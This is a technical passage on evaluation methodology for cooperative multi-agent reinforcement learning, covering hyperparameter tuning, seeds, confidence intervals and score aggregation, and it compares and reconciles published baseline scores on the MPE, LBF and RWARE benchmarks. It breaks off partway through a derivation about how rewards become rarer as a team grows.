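Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter must choose, such as the learning rate and network size. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each method on one task per environment and used the best settings for the other tasks in that environment. The tuning tasks were speaker-listener in MPE, 15x15-3p-5f in LBF and tiny-4ag in RWARE.

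For most methods, a full grid of the values they list would have 192 combinations. They ran each combination they tried with three random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's random events, so a full grid would take 576 runs for each of these methods in each environment. Tuning on every task would multiply that. The final experiments alone used 138,916 processor hours, or about 16 years on a single core.

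Tuning on one task favours methods whose best settings carry over to the others. The final results also include the tuning tasks, to which every method has had a chance to adapt. Three seeds are also too few to choose settings reliably. If all 192 combinations were equally good, the highest three-run average would still be about 1.6 standard deviations of a single run above the true value. Rerunning the chosen combination with new seeds corrects its score but doesn't show whether another combination was better.

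Other approaches need less compute for tuning. Papadopoulos and colleagues used default or previously published settings and say that preliminary tests showed no significant differences. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for the one setting that works best across a set of environments, which rewards methods that need little adjustment. However, limited tuning can leave the baseline weak, which makes a new method look good. Formanek and colleagues built simple, careful baselines with fixed settings for each environment, and these matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets.

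Separate tuning also affects what a comparison can explain. In RWARE, the tuned versions of IA2C and MAA2C have the same listed settings, so the difference between their scores comes from the critic. The tuned IPPO has a network with memory and the tuned MAPPO does not, so their scores show which complete method did better but can't isolate the effect of MAPPO's centralised critic. To find out why one method wins, an experimenter has to change one part at a time.

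### How agents choose actions in a test

A trained actor gives a probability for each action. In a test, the agent can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. Papoudakis and colleagues sampled. For Q-learning methods, they tuned whether agents would have a 5% chance of taking a random action, which was meant to keep them from getting stuck. All the Q-learning methods used this setting in RWARE. *Coordination Matters* instead tests every policy deterministically.

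Sampling each agent's actions, instead of always taking the most likely one, can help or hurt a team. Two robots that meet in an aisle may need the randomness to get past each other. In LBF, if three agents beside an item each load with probability 0.9, they load together in 73% of steps, but they would do so every time if each took its most likely action. Testing both ways takes little extra work, and a large gap between the two results is informative. For example, a team that does well only with sampling may be relying on chance to break deadlocks.

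### The best score or the average score

Papoudakis and colleagues tested each method 41 times during training, running 100 episodes each time. They report the maximum return, which is the return at the test with the highest average across seeds, and the average return over all 41 tests. The maximum measures how good the agents became, while the average also depends on how quickly they learned.

The ranking of algorithms can depend on whether a reader compares maximum or average returns. In speaker-listener, QMIX had a better maximum than IA2C (−11.56 against −12.60) but a worse average (−21.29 against −17.61). The average also depends on the training budget, since a longer run includes more tests taken after the agents have learned.

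The highest of 41 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend saving the best policy found during training and testing it again on ten times as many episodes. The resulting score, called the absolute metric, is unbiased because the new episodes played no part in choosing the policy.

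### Seeds and confidence intervals

Two training runs of the same method can end with very different results because one finds a good strategy early and the other never does. A thousand test episodes from one run measure that run precisely but are little help in predicting how another will perform, so the sample size for comparing methods is the number of independent training runs.

If the scores of $n$ runs are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the method's true average is the sample mean plus or minus $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is larger for small samples.

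| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 $s$ |
| 5 | 1.24 $s$ |
| 10 | 0.72 $s$ |
| 20 | 0.47 $s$ |

Papoudakis and colleagues used five runs, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the effect of adding seeds on eight tasks. The interval was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, but warns that results from few seeds can look settled when they aren't. Using few seeds is a bad idea on RWARE because scores there can vary widely between runs.

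Ignoring the interval altogether is worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study of Atari games in which researchers compared averages from five runs per task. A change that did nothing appeared to help more than half the time. This happens because even when two methods are equally good, one will still have the higher average.

The confidence level of the intervals matters too. Papadopoulos and colleagues report 75% intervals, also from five runs. For the same data, a 75% interval is about half as wide as a 95% one, so their error bars look narrower than those of Papoudakis and colleagues even when the results are equally uncertain.

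Experimenters can also pair runs by seed. If both methods face the same random starts, comparing them seed by seed cancels out part of the luck. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) uses eight paired seeds for each of three MPE tasks. It also excludes runs interrupted by a hardware fault instead of counting them as zero. Experimenters should set such rules before seeing any scores.

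### Combining scores from several tasks

A return of 0.9 is good in LBF and terrible in RWARE, so researchers rescale returns before averaging across tasks. Both Papoudakis and colleagues and Gorsane and colleagues use

$$\text{normalised } G = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}},$$

where $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any method in the comparison achieved on the task.

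A method's normalised score therefore depends on its competitors. On the cooperative-only 8x8 LBF task, QMIX scored 0.96, the best methods 1.00 and the worst, MADDPG, 0.46, so QMIX's normalised score is 0.93. Without MADDPG and COMA, the same 0.96 would be the lowest score and would be normalised to 0. LBF returns already run from 0 to 1 and don't need rescaling. For the other environments, fixed reference points such as a random policy and a published baseline would avoid the problem.

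Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising the rescaled scores with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of runs and averages the rest, so one freak result can't decide the outcome. But in sparse-reward tasks the bottom quarter may matter. Suppose eight RWARE runs score 0, 0, 30, 30, 32, 32, 34 and 34. The ordinary mean is 24 and the interquartile mean is 31, which hides that the method failed completely in a quarter of its runs. The number of failed runs should therefore be reported beside the interquartile mean.

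The choice of tasks can change which method comes out ahead. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, in which QMIX beat VDN across 14 battles. On a plausible selection of six battles, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Experimenters should therefore fix the list of tasks in advance. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* recommends avoiding aggregate scores, because methods respond to their settings differently in each environment. Experimenters who do report an aggregate should at least include the score for every task.

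### What researchers report

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022 and counted how many followed basic practices.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Stated how long the agents trained | 87% |
| Stated the number of independent runs | 71% |
| Gave a measure of spread | 65% |
| Used more than one environment | 51% |
| Released their code | 48% |
| Stated the number of test episodes | 35% |
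| Stated how often they tested during training | 27% |
| Used a statistical test | 1% |

These omissions make it hard to find out why published scores for the same method disagree. Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol with the following defaults:

- two million training steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy ones;
- ten independent runs per method and task;
- 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, and 320 for the absolute metric;
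- 95% confidence intervals for each task, and the interquartile mean across tasks;
- the same computing budget for tuning every baseline;
- publication of all settings, code and raw results.

They took several of the numbers from common practice in SMAC and say that other environments may need different ones. RWARE does, because testing would take more steps than training. Testing every 10,000 steps over 40 million training steps means 4,000 tests, and with 32 episodes of 500 steps per test, that adds up to 64 million testing steps. The 41 tests that Papoudakis and colleagues ran need only about two million.

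A follow-up by Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. Its measure of metric reporting fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and a fifth of the new papers did not state how they combined results. Few researchers used LBF or RWARE. But the protocol appeared only in September 2022, so many of these papers were probably finished too early to follow it. More recent practice is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues still used five seeds in 2025, but they published training times, which few earlier papers had done.

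The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that rigorous benchmarks often require a prohibitive amount of computation and that researchers should also run other kinds of experiment. This is less of a problem for small environments rewritten in JAX, where a thousand runs can take minutes.

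### A checklist for tiny-4ag

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a critic that takes the whole warehouse as input helps four robots on the tiny map. IPPO and MAPPO differ only in the critic's input if everything else is equal.

1. **Task.** Use rware-tiny-4ag-v2 from release 2.0.0 of the original package, with four requests, a 3x3 view and 500 steps. Write all of this down, including what happens when robots collide.
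2. **Reward.** Give every robot the sum of the four rewards, and count each delivery once when reporting the return.
3. **Methods.** Use the same actor network for IPPO and MAPPO, with memory and with parameter sharing. Change only what the critic sees.
4. **Tuning.** Tune on tiny-2ag, so that the test task stays unseen. Three learning rates, two network sizes and two weights for the exploration bonus give 12 combinations, or 36 runs per method with three seeds each.
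5. **Budget.** Train both for 40 million steps. Both are on-policy, so the tenfold rule does not arise. If QMIX joins the comparison, report it at four million and at 40 million.
6. **Runs.** Use ten new seeds per method. At the simulation speeds that Papoudakis and colleagues measured on a laptop, the 20 final runs need about 180 hours and the 72 tuning runs about 360, before counting the time spent on learning.
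7. **Tests during training.** Run 100 episodes at the start and after every million steps, with sampled actions, and publish the full curves.
8. **Final test.** Take the best saved policy from each run and play 320 new episodes with sampled actions, then another 320 with the most likely ones.
9. **Statistics.** Report the difference between the two averages with a 95% confidence interval, all 20 individual scores, and the number of runs that never learned to deliver. A single task needs no normalisation.
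10. **Release.** Publish the code, the settings, the seeds and the raw returns, including those from tuning.

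## What the standard methods score, and why published results disagree

The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues is the natural source of baseline scores because most later studies use its environments or training software. The table gives its results on six tasks with parameter sharing. Each score is the average of five runs at the best of the 41 tests during training. Higher is better, including in spread, where every score is negative.

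| Method | Spread | Tag | LBF 10x10-3p-3f | LBF 15x15-3p-5f | RWARE tiny-4ag | RWARE small-4ag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | −132.63 | 22.18 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| IA2C | −134.43 | 17.44 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 26.34 | 6.54 |
| IPPO | −133.86 | 19.44 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 31.82 | 19.78 |
| MADDPG | −141.70 | 12.50 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| COMA | −204.31 | 8.72 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
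| MAA2C | −129.90 | 19.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 32.50 | 10.30 |
| MAPPO | −133.54 | 18.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 49.42 | 27.00 |
| VDN | −131.03 | 24.50 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| QMIX | −126.62 | 31.18 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

No method scores best on every task. QMIX scores highest on the particle tasks spread and tag. On the 15x15 foraging map, IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO collect most of the food, while the other five methods score below 0.2. The same four are the only ones that learn to deliver shelves in the robotic warehouse. MAPPO averages 49.42 deliveries on the tiny-4ag warehouse task, while VDN and QMIX average less than one.

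MAPPO has a clear lead on tiny-4ag because the 95% intervals for IPPO and MAA2C, though wide, both end below 43. QMIX's lead on tag depends on the measure. Averaged over all 41 tests, QMIX scores 15.00 and VDN 15.24 with the same number of training steps, so QMIX ended up with better predators but did not learn faster.

### Why five methods failed in the warehouse

Papoudakis and colleagues offer several explanations for the near-zero scores in RWARE. One is that value decomposition needs frequent rewards to learn how to divide the team's value among the agents. Another is that large networks that take every agent's observations and actions as input need more reward to train. Neither explains why IQL scores only 0.72 on tiny-4ag, no better than VDN's 0.80, since IQL doesn't divide value or use such a network.

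The table fits better with a further suggestion, that state-action values are hard to learn when rewards are rare. IQL, VDN, QMIX, MADDPG and COMA estimate a value for each action, and all five fail. The four methods that succeed estimate only how good the current situation is and leave the choice of action to a separate actor.

Training length complicates this explanation. Four of the five methods that failed trained for four million steps in RWARE, a tenth of what the successful methods had. The fifth, COMA, trained for the full 40 million and still averaged only 1.16. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its weakness to very noisy estimates of how much each agent's action mattered.

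The exploration schedule is another likely cause. The Q-learning methods start with entirely random actions and reduce the random share to 5% on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have found a reward. In RWARE, IQL, VDN and QMIX did this over 50,000 steps, or 100 episodes. Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, measured a random policy at 0.05 deliveries per episode on tiny-2ag. At that rate, two robots would make about five deliveries in those 100 episodes even if they acted randomly throughout. After that, 95% of their actions followed value estimates based on a handful of rewards. An actor has no such schedule. It starts close to random, and a bonus for varied actions helps keep it there until rewards shift it towards better actions.

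The search for good settings was unlikely to reveal this problem. It tried only two schedule lengths, 50,000 and 200,000 steps, and if nearly every run scores close to zero, chance mostly determines which one is selected.

Papoudakis and colleagues also attribute MAPPO's advantage over MAA2C to PPO's limit on the size of each update, which lets it learn from each batch several times. That may be right, but the versions of the two algorithms they tuned for RWARE also differ in several other ways.

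| Setting in RWARE | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Units per network layer | 64 | 128 |
| Steps of reward used in each update | 5 | 10 |
| Weight of the bonus for varied actions | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Standardised rewards | Yes | No |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 |

Using ten steps of reward instead of five carries the effect of a delivery twice as far back in a single update, which should help in a task with long action sequences. The scores show that the MAPPO package as a whole works better, but not which part is responsible.

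### Value decomposition in foraging

Papoudakis and colleagues describe value decomposition more favorably in the text of their benchmark paper than their results table supports. They write that the value decomposition methods QMIX and VDN equal or beat every other method on most tasks outside the warehouse. This holds in StarCraft, where one or both are best, or statistically level with the best, in four of the five battles. In foraging, they match the top score on only two of seven tasks, both on the small 8x8 grid. On 15x15-3p-5f, QMIX scores 0.09 and IA2C 0.89. With four agents and three items on the same grid, QMIX scores 0.15 and MAA2C 1.00.

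They also say that value decomposition improves on IQL across most tasks, but IQL beats both VDN and QMIX on three of the five foraging tasks larger than 8x8. Based on the reported scores, IA2C or MAA2C is the better baseline to start with for LBF.

Value decomposition may still be better suited to large foraging maps than these scores suggest. VDN and QMIX trained for two million steps there, against 20 million for the actor-critic methods, and Papoudakis and colleagues did not test them with longer training. IQL trained for the same two million steps and also did badly on the 15x15 maps, so the failure isn't specific to value decomposition.

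In MPE, Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that QMIX does well because its mixing network can represent more complicated interactions than VDN's simple sum. The scores on tag are consistent with this, with IQL at 22.18, VDN at 24.50 and QMIX at 31.18. However, their tuned QMIX for MPE also uses a network with memory, while their tuned IQL and VDN do not. Predators in tag cannot see their partners' velocities directly, so memory could help them judge where a partner is heading. Running VDN with memory would show how much of the difference comes from the mixing network.

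### What parameter sharing adds

All the scores so far come from agents that share one network. Papoudakis and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with a separate network for each agent. This usually lowered scores in the warehouse, with larger drops on the small map, where rewards are rarer.

| Method | tiny-4ag, shared | tiny-4ag, separate | small-4ag, shared | small-4ag, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
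| IA2C | 26.34 | 18.02 | 6.54 | 3.10 |
| IPPO | 31.82 | 14.10 | 19.78 | 5.78 |
| MAA2C | 32.50 | 31.56 | 10.30 | 5.00 |
| MAPPO | 49.42 | 38.74 | 27.00 | 13.78 |

If the four robots share a network, one robot's delivery trains the policy they all use, whereas robots with separate networks must each discover deliveries for themselves.

The foraging results for separate networks contain an error. For QMIX on 10x10-3p-3f, the appendix gives a best score of 0.22 and an average over all tests of 0.81, but the best score cannot be lower than the average. IQL (0.54 and 0.77) and VDN (0.39 and 0.80) have the same problem on that task, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong. These figures are therefore not a safe basis for judging whether sharing networks helps Q-learning in LBF.

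Sharing may hurt when agents need to behave differently. Papoudakis and colleagues tested the penalty game, in which each player picks one of three actions. If the players choose opposite outer actions, both get 10. If they choose the same outer action, both receive a penalty, and if both choose the middle action, they get a safe 2. The best possible total over 25 rounds is 250. With sharing and a penalty of 25 or more, all nine methods ended at about 50, the total for choosing the middle action every round. With separate networks and a penalty of 25, MAA2C averaged 130, as two perfect runs and three safe ones would. IPPO and MAPPO averaged 90, as one perfect run and four safe ones would. So few successful runs could be luck, but they are consistent with the idea that separate networks make it easier for players to take opposite actions.

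### Sharing experience instead of a network

Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC), the method that Christianos and colleagues introduced, lets agents learn from everyone's experience while keeping their own networks. It starts from independent actor-critic learning. Suppose that agent $k$ sees $o_k$, takes action $a_k$, receives its own reward $r_k$ and then sees $o_k'$. Agent $i$ can use its own critic $V_i$ to work out how much better than expected that step was:

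$$\delta_{i,k} = r_k + \gamma V_i(o_k') - V_i(o_k).$$

An independent learner uses only its own steps, where $k = i$. In SEAC, agent $i$ adjusts its policy $\pi_i$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\,\delta_{i,i}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid o_k)}\,\delta_{i,k}\log \pi_i(a_k \mid o_k).$$

The first term is the ordinary update, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The sum does the same for actions that teammates took. If a teammate delivers a shelf, agent $i$ becomes more likely to do what the teammate did in that position, even if agent $i$ has never delivered a shelf.

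The fraction corrects for the teammate having followed a different policy. If the teammate turned left with probability 0.5 and agent $i$ would have done so with probability 0.25, the step counts half as much. Such corrections can make learning unstable when the policies are very different. Christianos and colleagues found that most of the weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents had learned similar but not identical policies. The critic learns from teammates' steps in the same way. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much other agents' experience counts. Christianos and colleagues set it to 1 because its value hardly affected the results.

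The method assumes that all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, and that a behavior that works for one agent would work for another in its place. This is true of the robots in RWARE but not of the agents in speaker-listener, where the listener has nothing to learn from the speaker's choice of symbol.

Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with independent actor-critic learning, a single policy copied to every agent, and QMIX. They ran each method with five seeds.

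| Task | Independent | One shared policy | SEAC | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE tiny-4ag | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.00 |
| RWARE small-4ag | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 |
| LBF 8x8-2p-2f, cooperative-only | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Predator-prey with sparse rewards | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 |

In the predator-prey task, a version of tag with a slow prey, predators are rewarded only when at least two of them reach the prey together. Independent learners never learned to do this. In the warehouse, SEAC improved on independent learning by 12% on the tiny map and 74% on the small one. Its extra computation added less than 4% to the running time on every task.

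The comparison is reasonably fair to independent learning, because Christianos and colleagues tuned the settings for that method and then used them unchanged for SEAC. It is less fair to QMIX, which had to learn from the sum of the robots' rewards while the independent learners received their own. To test the effect of this difference, the researchers trained independent learners on the summed reward in the easiest warehouse task. Those still learned, so the summed reward alone is unlikely to explain QMIX's scores of zero.

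SEAC doesn't help in every task with sparse rewards. In a StarCraft battle that rewarded only the final result, none of the methods learned to win, and SEAC's agents learned to run away. A version of experience sharing for Q-learning helped less than SEAC did.

### When one agent learns first

Christianos and colleagues think SEAC scores higher partly because it keeps the agents at a similar level of skill. With independent learning on small-4ag, one robot often improved well before the others, and the robot that was slowest to learn finished with the lowest return. The early learner can fill all the requests by itself, which stalls its teammates' learning.

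In other tasks too, less advanced teammates hold back the more advanced agent. A predator that has learned to chase can't catch the prey if its partners don't know how to approach it. In StarCraft, a unit that attacks while its teammates wander will lose, and may wrongly learn that fighting is a bad idea.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because SEAC also gives each robot more experience to learn from. That could account for much of the gain even if keeping the robots equally skilled had no effect. The single shared policy, which also learned from all the robots' experience, was meant to test for this. It did worse than independent learning in the warehouse, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to the robots being unable to develop different behaviour.

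That result seems to contradict Papoudakis and colleagues, who found that shared networks raised warehouse scores. A likely reason is that they feed each agent's identity number into the network, so robots sharing a network can still act differently, while Christianos and colleagues describe their version as identical copies of one policy. The two studies also use different rewards, and neither isolates the cause.

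Published scores differ even for independent learners. For independent actor-critic learning with separate networks, Christianos and colleagues reported 40.10 deliveries on tiny-4ag, while Papoudakis and colleagues reported 18.02. On small-4ag, the figures were 13.75 and 3.10. Both groups used five-step returns, but Christianos and colleagues gave each robot its own reward, while Papoudakis and colleagues used a common one. A common reward makes each robot's contribution harder to detect, so lower scores are expected with it. The learning rates and software also differed, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

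### Two later studies with very different warehouse scores

Two recent studies disagree with the benchmark much more sharply. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Method | Papoudakis and colleagues | Allman and colleagues | *Coordination Matters* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny-2ag | QMIX | 0.14 ± 0.19 | 3.25 | – |
| tiny-2ag | IPPO | 20.22 ± 1.76 | 0.38 | 2.72 ± 1.71 |
| tiny-2ag | MAPPO | 21.16 ± 1.50 | – | 3.40 ± 5.12 |
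| tiny-4ag | IPPO | 31.82 ± 10.71 | – | 18.53 ± 12.70 |
| tiny-4ag | MAPPO | 49.42 ± 1.22 | – | 4.70 ± 6.22 |
| small-4ag | QMIX | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 2.10 | – |
| small-4ag | IPPO | 19.78 ± 3.12 | – | 2.71 ± 1.89 |
| small-4ag | MAPPO | 27.00 ± 1.80 | – | 0.12 ± 0.31 |

Taken alone, the results from Allman and colleagues suggest that value decomposition is far better than independent learning in a warehouse, while the original benchmark suggests the opposite. In *Coordination Matters*, IPPO is well ahead of MAPPO with four robots, but MAPPO was ahead in the benchmark. The studies set up their experiments as follows.

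| | Papoudakis and colleagues | Allman and colleagues | *Coordination Matters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | QMIX 4 million, others in the table above 40 million | QMIX 20–30 million, IPPO 5 or 20 million | 40 million |
| Settings | Tuned on tiny-4ag | QMIX adjusted heavily, IPPO's settings not given | EPyMARL's standard settings, no search per environment |
| Reward | Common | Common | Common, the sum of individual rewards |
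| Actions in tests | Sampled for IPPO and MAPPO, 5% random for QMIX | Not stated | Deterministic |
| Score | Best of 41 tests | "Test return" | Average of trained policies |
| Runs | 5 | Not stated | 5 |
| Task version | v1 | v2 for tiny-2ag, v1 for small-4ag | v2 |

The reward is therefore an unlikely cause of these conflicts, because all three studies gave the robots a common one.

### QMIX at 3.25 and IPPO at 0.38

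Allman and colleagues wrote their paper for an artificial intelligence course at Oral Roberts University and state that it is "not a formal research publication." They don't report the number of runs or any intervals for the warehouse scores, so readers can't tell how much the scores depended on luck.

Its higher QMIX score is still plausible. Allman and colleagues first trained with the default settings for two million steps and saw no learning. They then trained for 20 million steps with larger batches and a larger replay buffer, and reduced the exploration rate over five million steps instead of 50,000. A random policy makes 0.05 deliveries per episode, so it would make about 500 in five million steps, compared with five in 50,000. The actual number would be lower because exploration declines during that period, but QMIX would still have many more rewards to learn from.

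Allman and colleagues conclude that the longer exploration schedule was critical. QMIX did deliver more after their changes, but they changed four settings together, so it is only a well-motivated guess that the schedule was the main reason. Their paper is also inconsistent about the size of the memory, giving it as 200,000 in one place and as a "32-episode buffer" in another.

Some evidence suggests there is no simple fix. Christianos and colleagues included exploration rates in their search when they tuned QMIX and still got no deliveries. Papadopoulos and colleagues also saw almost none after 40 million steps, though on harder versions of the tasks.

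The IPPO result is much weaker evidence. The 0.38 comes from what Allman and colleagues call "advanced" IPPO, which they trained for only five million steps, an eighth of the training in the original benchmark. They trained their plain IPPO for 20 million steps, as long as QMIX on this task, and it scored 0.13.

A shorter run doesn't explain that lower score. In the benchmark, IPPO averaged 20.22 deliveries in its best test on tiny-2ag and 12.63 across all 41 tests. If it had scored no more than 0.13 throughout the first 20 million steps, the overall average could have been at most about 10, so it must have passed 0.13 within the first half of training. Something else must have held back the later version, such as its settings or a mistake in the code, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

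The claim that QMIX beats independent learning by a factor of 8.5 comes from comparing an improved QMIX with an IPPO that scored far below its published level. Even the improved QMIX made only 16% as many deliveries as the benchmark's IPPO. The result is a good reason to give QMIX a longer exploration schedule, but not to prefer it to IPPO in RWARE.

### MAPPO at 0.12 deliveries

The other conflict is harder to explain. *Coordination Matters* reports 0.12 deliveries per episode for MAPPO on small-4ag, while the benchmark reports 27.00. Both studies trained MAPPO for 40 million steps with five seeds, on the same map with four robots and a common reward. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance is not a reasonable explanation.

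The disagreement is stronger for some results than for others. For IPPO on tiny-4ag, the two intervals overlap, so the newer study's lower average might be partly luck. The newer study's MAPPO runs also vary much more than the benchmark's. On tiny-4ag, their interval is wider than their average, so some runs must have learned far more than others. The benchmark's interval was only 1.22 either side of 49.42.

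The most likely explanation for the difference is the settings. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned theirs on tiny-4ag, while *Coordination Matters* kept EPyMARL's standard settings for MAPPO and IPPO. The search by Papoudakis and colleagues suggests that RWARE needs different settings from MPE. For MAPPO, they chose standardised rewards, 64 units per layer and five-step returns on MPE, but unstandardised rewards, 128 units per layer and ten-step returns on RWARE. Nobody has yet shown which of these choices matters, or that they account for the whole difference.

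Deterministic testing could also contribute. *Coordination Matters* always takes each robot's most likely action during tests, which can leave robots stuck when they block each other. But IPPO still made 18.53 deliveries on tiny-4ag under the same rule, so deterministic testing doesn't reduce every team's deliveries to near zero, though it might hurt some policies more than others.

The benchmark reports the best of 41 tests, which raises its scores slightly, but far too little to explain the disagreement. MAPPO averaged 18.12 on small-4ag even with the early tests included, before it had learned much. The software versions also differ, but there is no evidence on how much that matters.

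Testing the saved MAPPO policies again with sampled actions would help narrow down the cause, and it needs no new training. If the team then made 20 or more deliveries, the cause would be the way actions were originally chosen in testing. If it still made almost none, the next step would be to retrain with the benchmark's settings.

### Foraging scores disagree too

*Coordination Matters* repeats four of the benchmark's LBF tasks. In each cell below, the first number comes from Papoudakis and colleagues and the second from the newer study.

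| Task | IQL | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x8-2p-2f-c | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| 8x8-2p-2f-2s-c | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.98 |
| 10x10-3p-3f | 0.93 / 0.30 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| 10x10-3p-3f-2s | 0.86 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.87 |

QMIX does much worse in the newer study on every task, and IQL does much worse with three agents. Training budgets in that study varied by task, so shorter training may be part of the reason. IPPO and MAPPO still do well, and even improve when agents have limited sight. Their LBF scores therefore seem to depend less on the exact set-up than QMIX's do.

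A lack of memory may explain part of the benchmark's low IPPO and MAPPO scores with limited sight, but some other setting must also matter. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned on a fully visible map, where agents have little to remember, and their search chose networks without memory for both methods. IA2C and MAA2C had memory and scored 0.94 and 0.96 on 10x10-3p-3f-2s. But when the agents had separate networks, the tuned IPPO also had memory and still scored only 0.72. The newer scores show that PPO itself isn't the problem.

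Published scores for independent actor-critic learning also disagree on 8x8-2p-2f-c, where Christianos and colleagues report 0.37 and Papoudakis and colleagues report 1.00. Christianos and colleagues ended episodes after 25 steps, while EPyMARL's example command for LBF allows 50. If Papoudakis and colleagues used the longer limit, their agents had twice as long to reach the food.

### StarCraft's leading methods on harder cooperative tasks

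Newer methods don't necessarily improve on these baselines. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, compares eleven methods on cooperative tasks, including the harder versions of LBF, RWARE and spread described earlier. Many of the methods became known for their results in StarCraft or Google Research Football, a simulated football game.

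Four of the eleven methods add an internal reward for exploring. EMC rewards curiosity, MASER sets intermediate goals, EOI encourages agents to become recognisably different, and CDS encourages varied behaviour while agents still share information. These methods should have an advantage where rewards are rare.

The main finding, however, is that many leading methods from StarCraft and football can do worse than standard ones on fully cooperative tasks. Some tasks remain very hard for all the leading methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that researchers have fitted their methods too closely to the two games, where much of the skill is in countering an opponent.

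That explanation is reasonable, but the settings could matter too. The study used default or previously published settings, which for several methods were developed on StarCraft. Such settings can work poorly in a warehouse, as QMIX's exploration schedule shows. A method that fails with them might do well after careful tuning, so the result is stronger evidence about how these methods perform as published than about the ideas behind them.

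### Scores to aim for

For the standard tasks below, the highest averages among all these studies still come from Papoudakis and colleagues.

| Task | Highest average | Method |
|---|---|---|
| RWARE tiny-2ag | 21.16 | MAPPO |
| RWARE tiny-4ag | 49.42 | MAPPO |
| RWARE small-4ag | 27.00 | MAPPO |
| LBF 10x10-3p-3f-2s | 0.96 | MAA2C |
| LBF 15x15-3p-5f | 0.89 | IA2C |
| LBF 15x15-4p-5f | 0.95 | MAA2C |
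| MPE speaker-listener | −10.68 | MAPPO |
| MPE spread | −126.62 | QMIX |
| MPE adversary | 12.17 | IPPO |
| MPE tag | 31.18 | QMIX |

SEAC comes close to MAPPO in the warehouse, with 45.11 on tiny-4ag and 23.96 on small-4ag. SEAC's scores come from the end of training with individual rewards, while MAPPO's come from its best test with a common reward. The gap is too small to say which method is better.

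For a new experiment in RWARE, MAPPO's 27.00 on small-4ag is a more useful target than its 49.42 on tiny-4ag, because Papoudakis and colleagues tuned on tiny-4ag. Their MAPPO used a shared network with 128 units per layer and no recurrent layers, a learning rate of 0.0005, an entropy coefficient of 0.001, ten-step returns and unstandardised rewards. It made four passes over each batch, with a clipping value of 0.2. An experimenter whose MAPPO baseline makes only a few deliveries should try these settings before concluding that a new method is better.

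## Adding agents and enlarging the grid

Most of the scores in the previous section come from teams of two to four agents, so they give little idea of how a method would do with ten or a hundred. A scaling test trains the same method on a series of larger tasks. The scores often fall, but it can be hard to tell why, because adding an agent or enlarging the grid usually changes several other things about the task.

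### Why rewards can become exponentially rare

Lowe and colleagues used a one-step game to show how learning can get harder as a team grows. In this game, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. Everyone receives 1 if they all choose 1, and 0 otherwise. If agent $i$ chooses 1 with probability $\theta_i$, the expected reward $J$ is the product of all the $\theta_i$. Every agent starts at $\theta_i = 0.5$, where the true gradient is

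$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} \theta_j = 0.5^{N-1}.$$

This is positive for every agent, so the team would do better if any agent chose 1 more often. The agents don't know the true gradient, so a policy gradient method estimates it by playing the game. From one play with actions $a_i$ and reward $R$, the estimate for agent $i$ is

$$\hat g_i = R\left(\frac{a_i}{\theta_i} - \frac{1-a_i}{1-\theta_i}\right) = 2R(2a_i - 1).$$

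The estimate is useful if it points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, which means that their inner product is positive:

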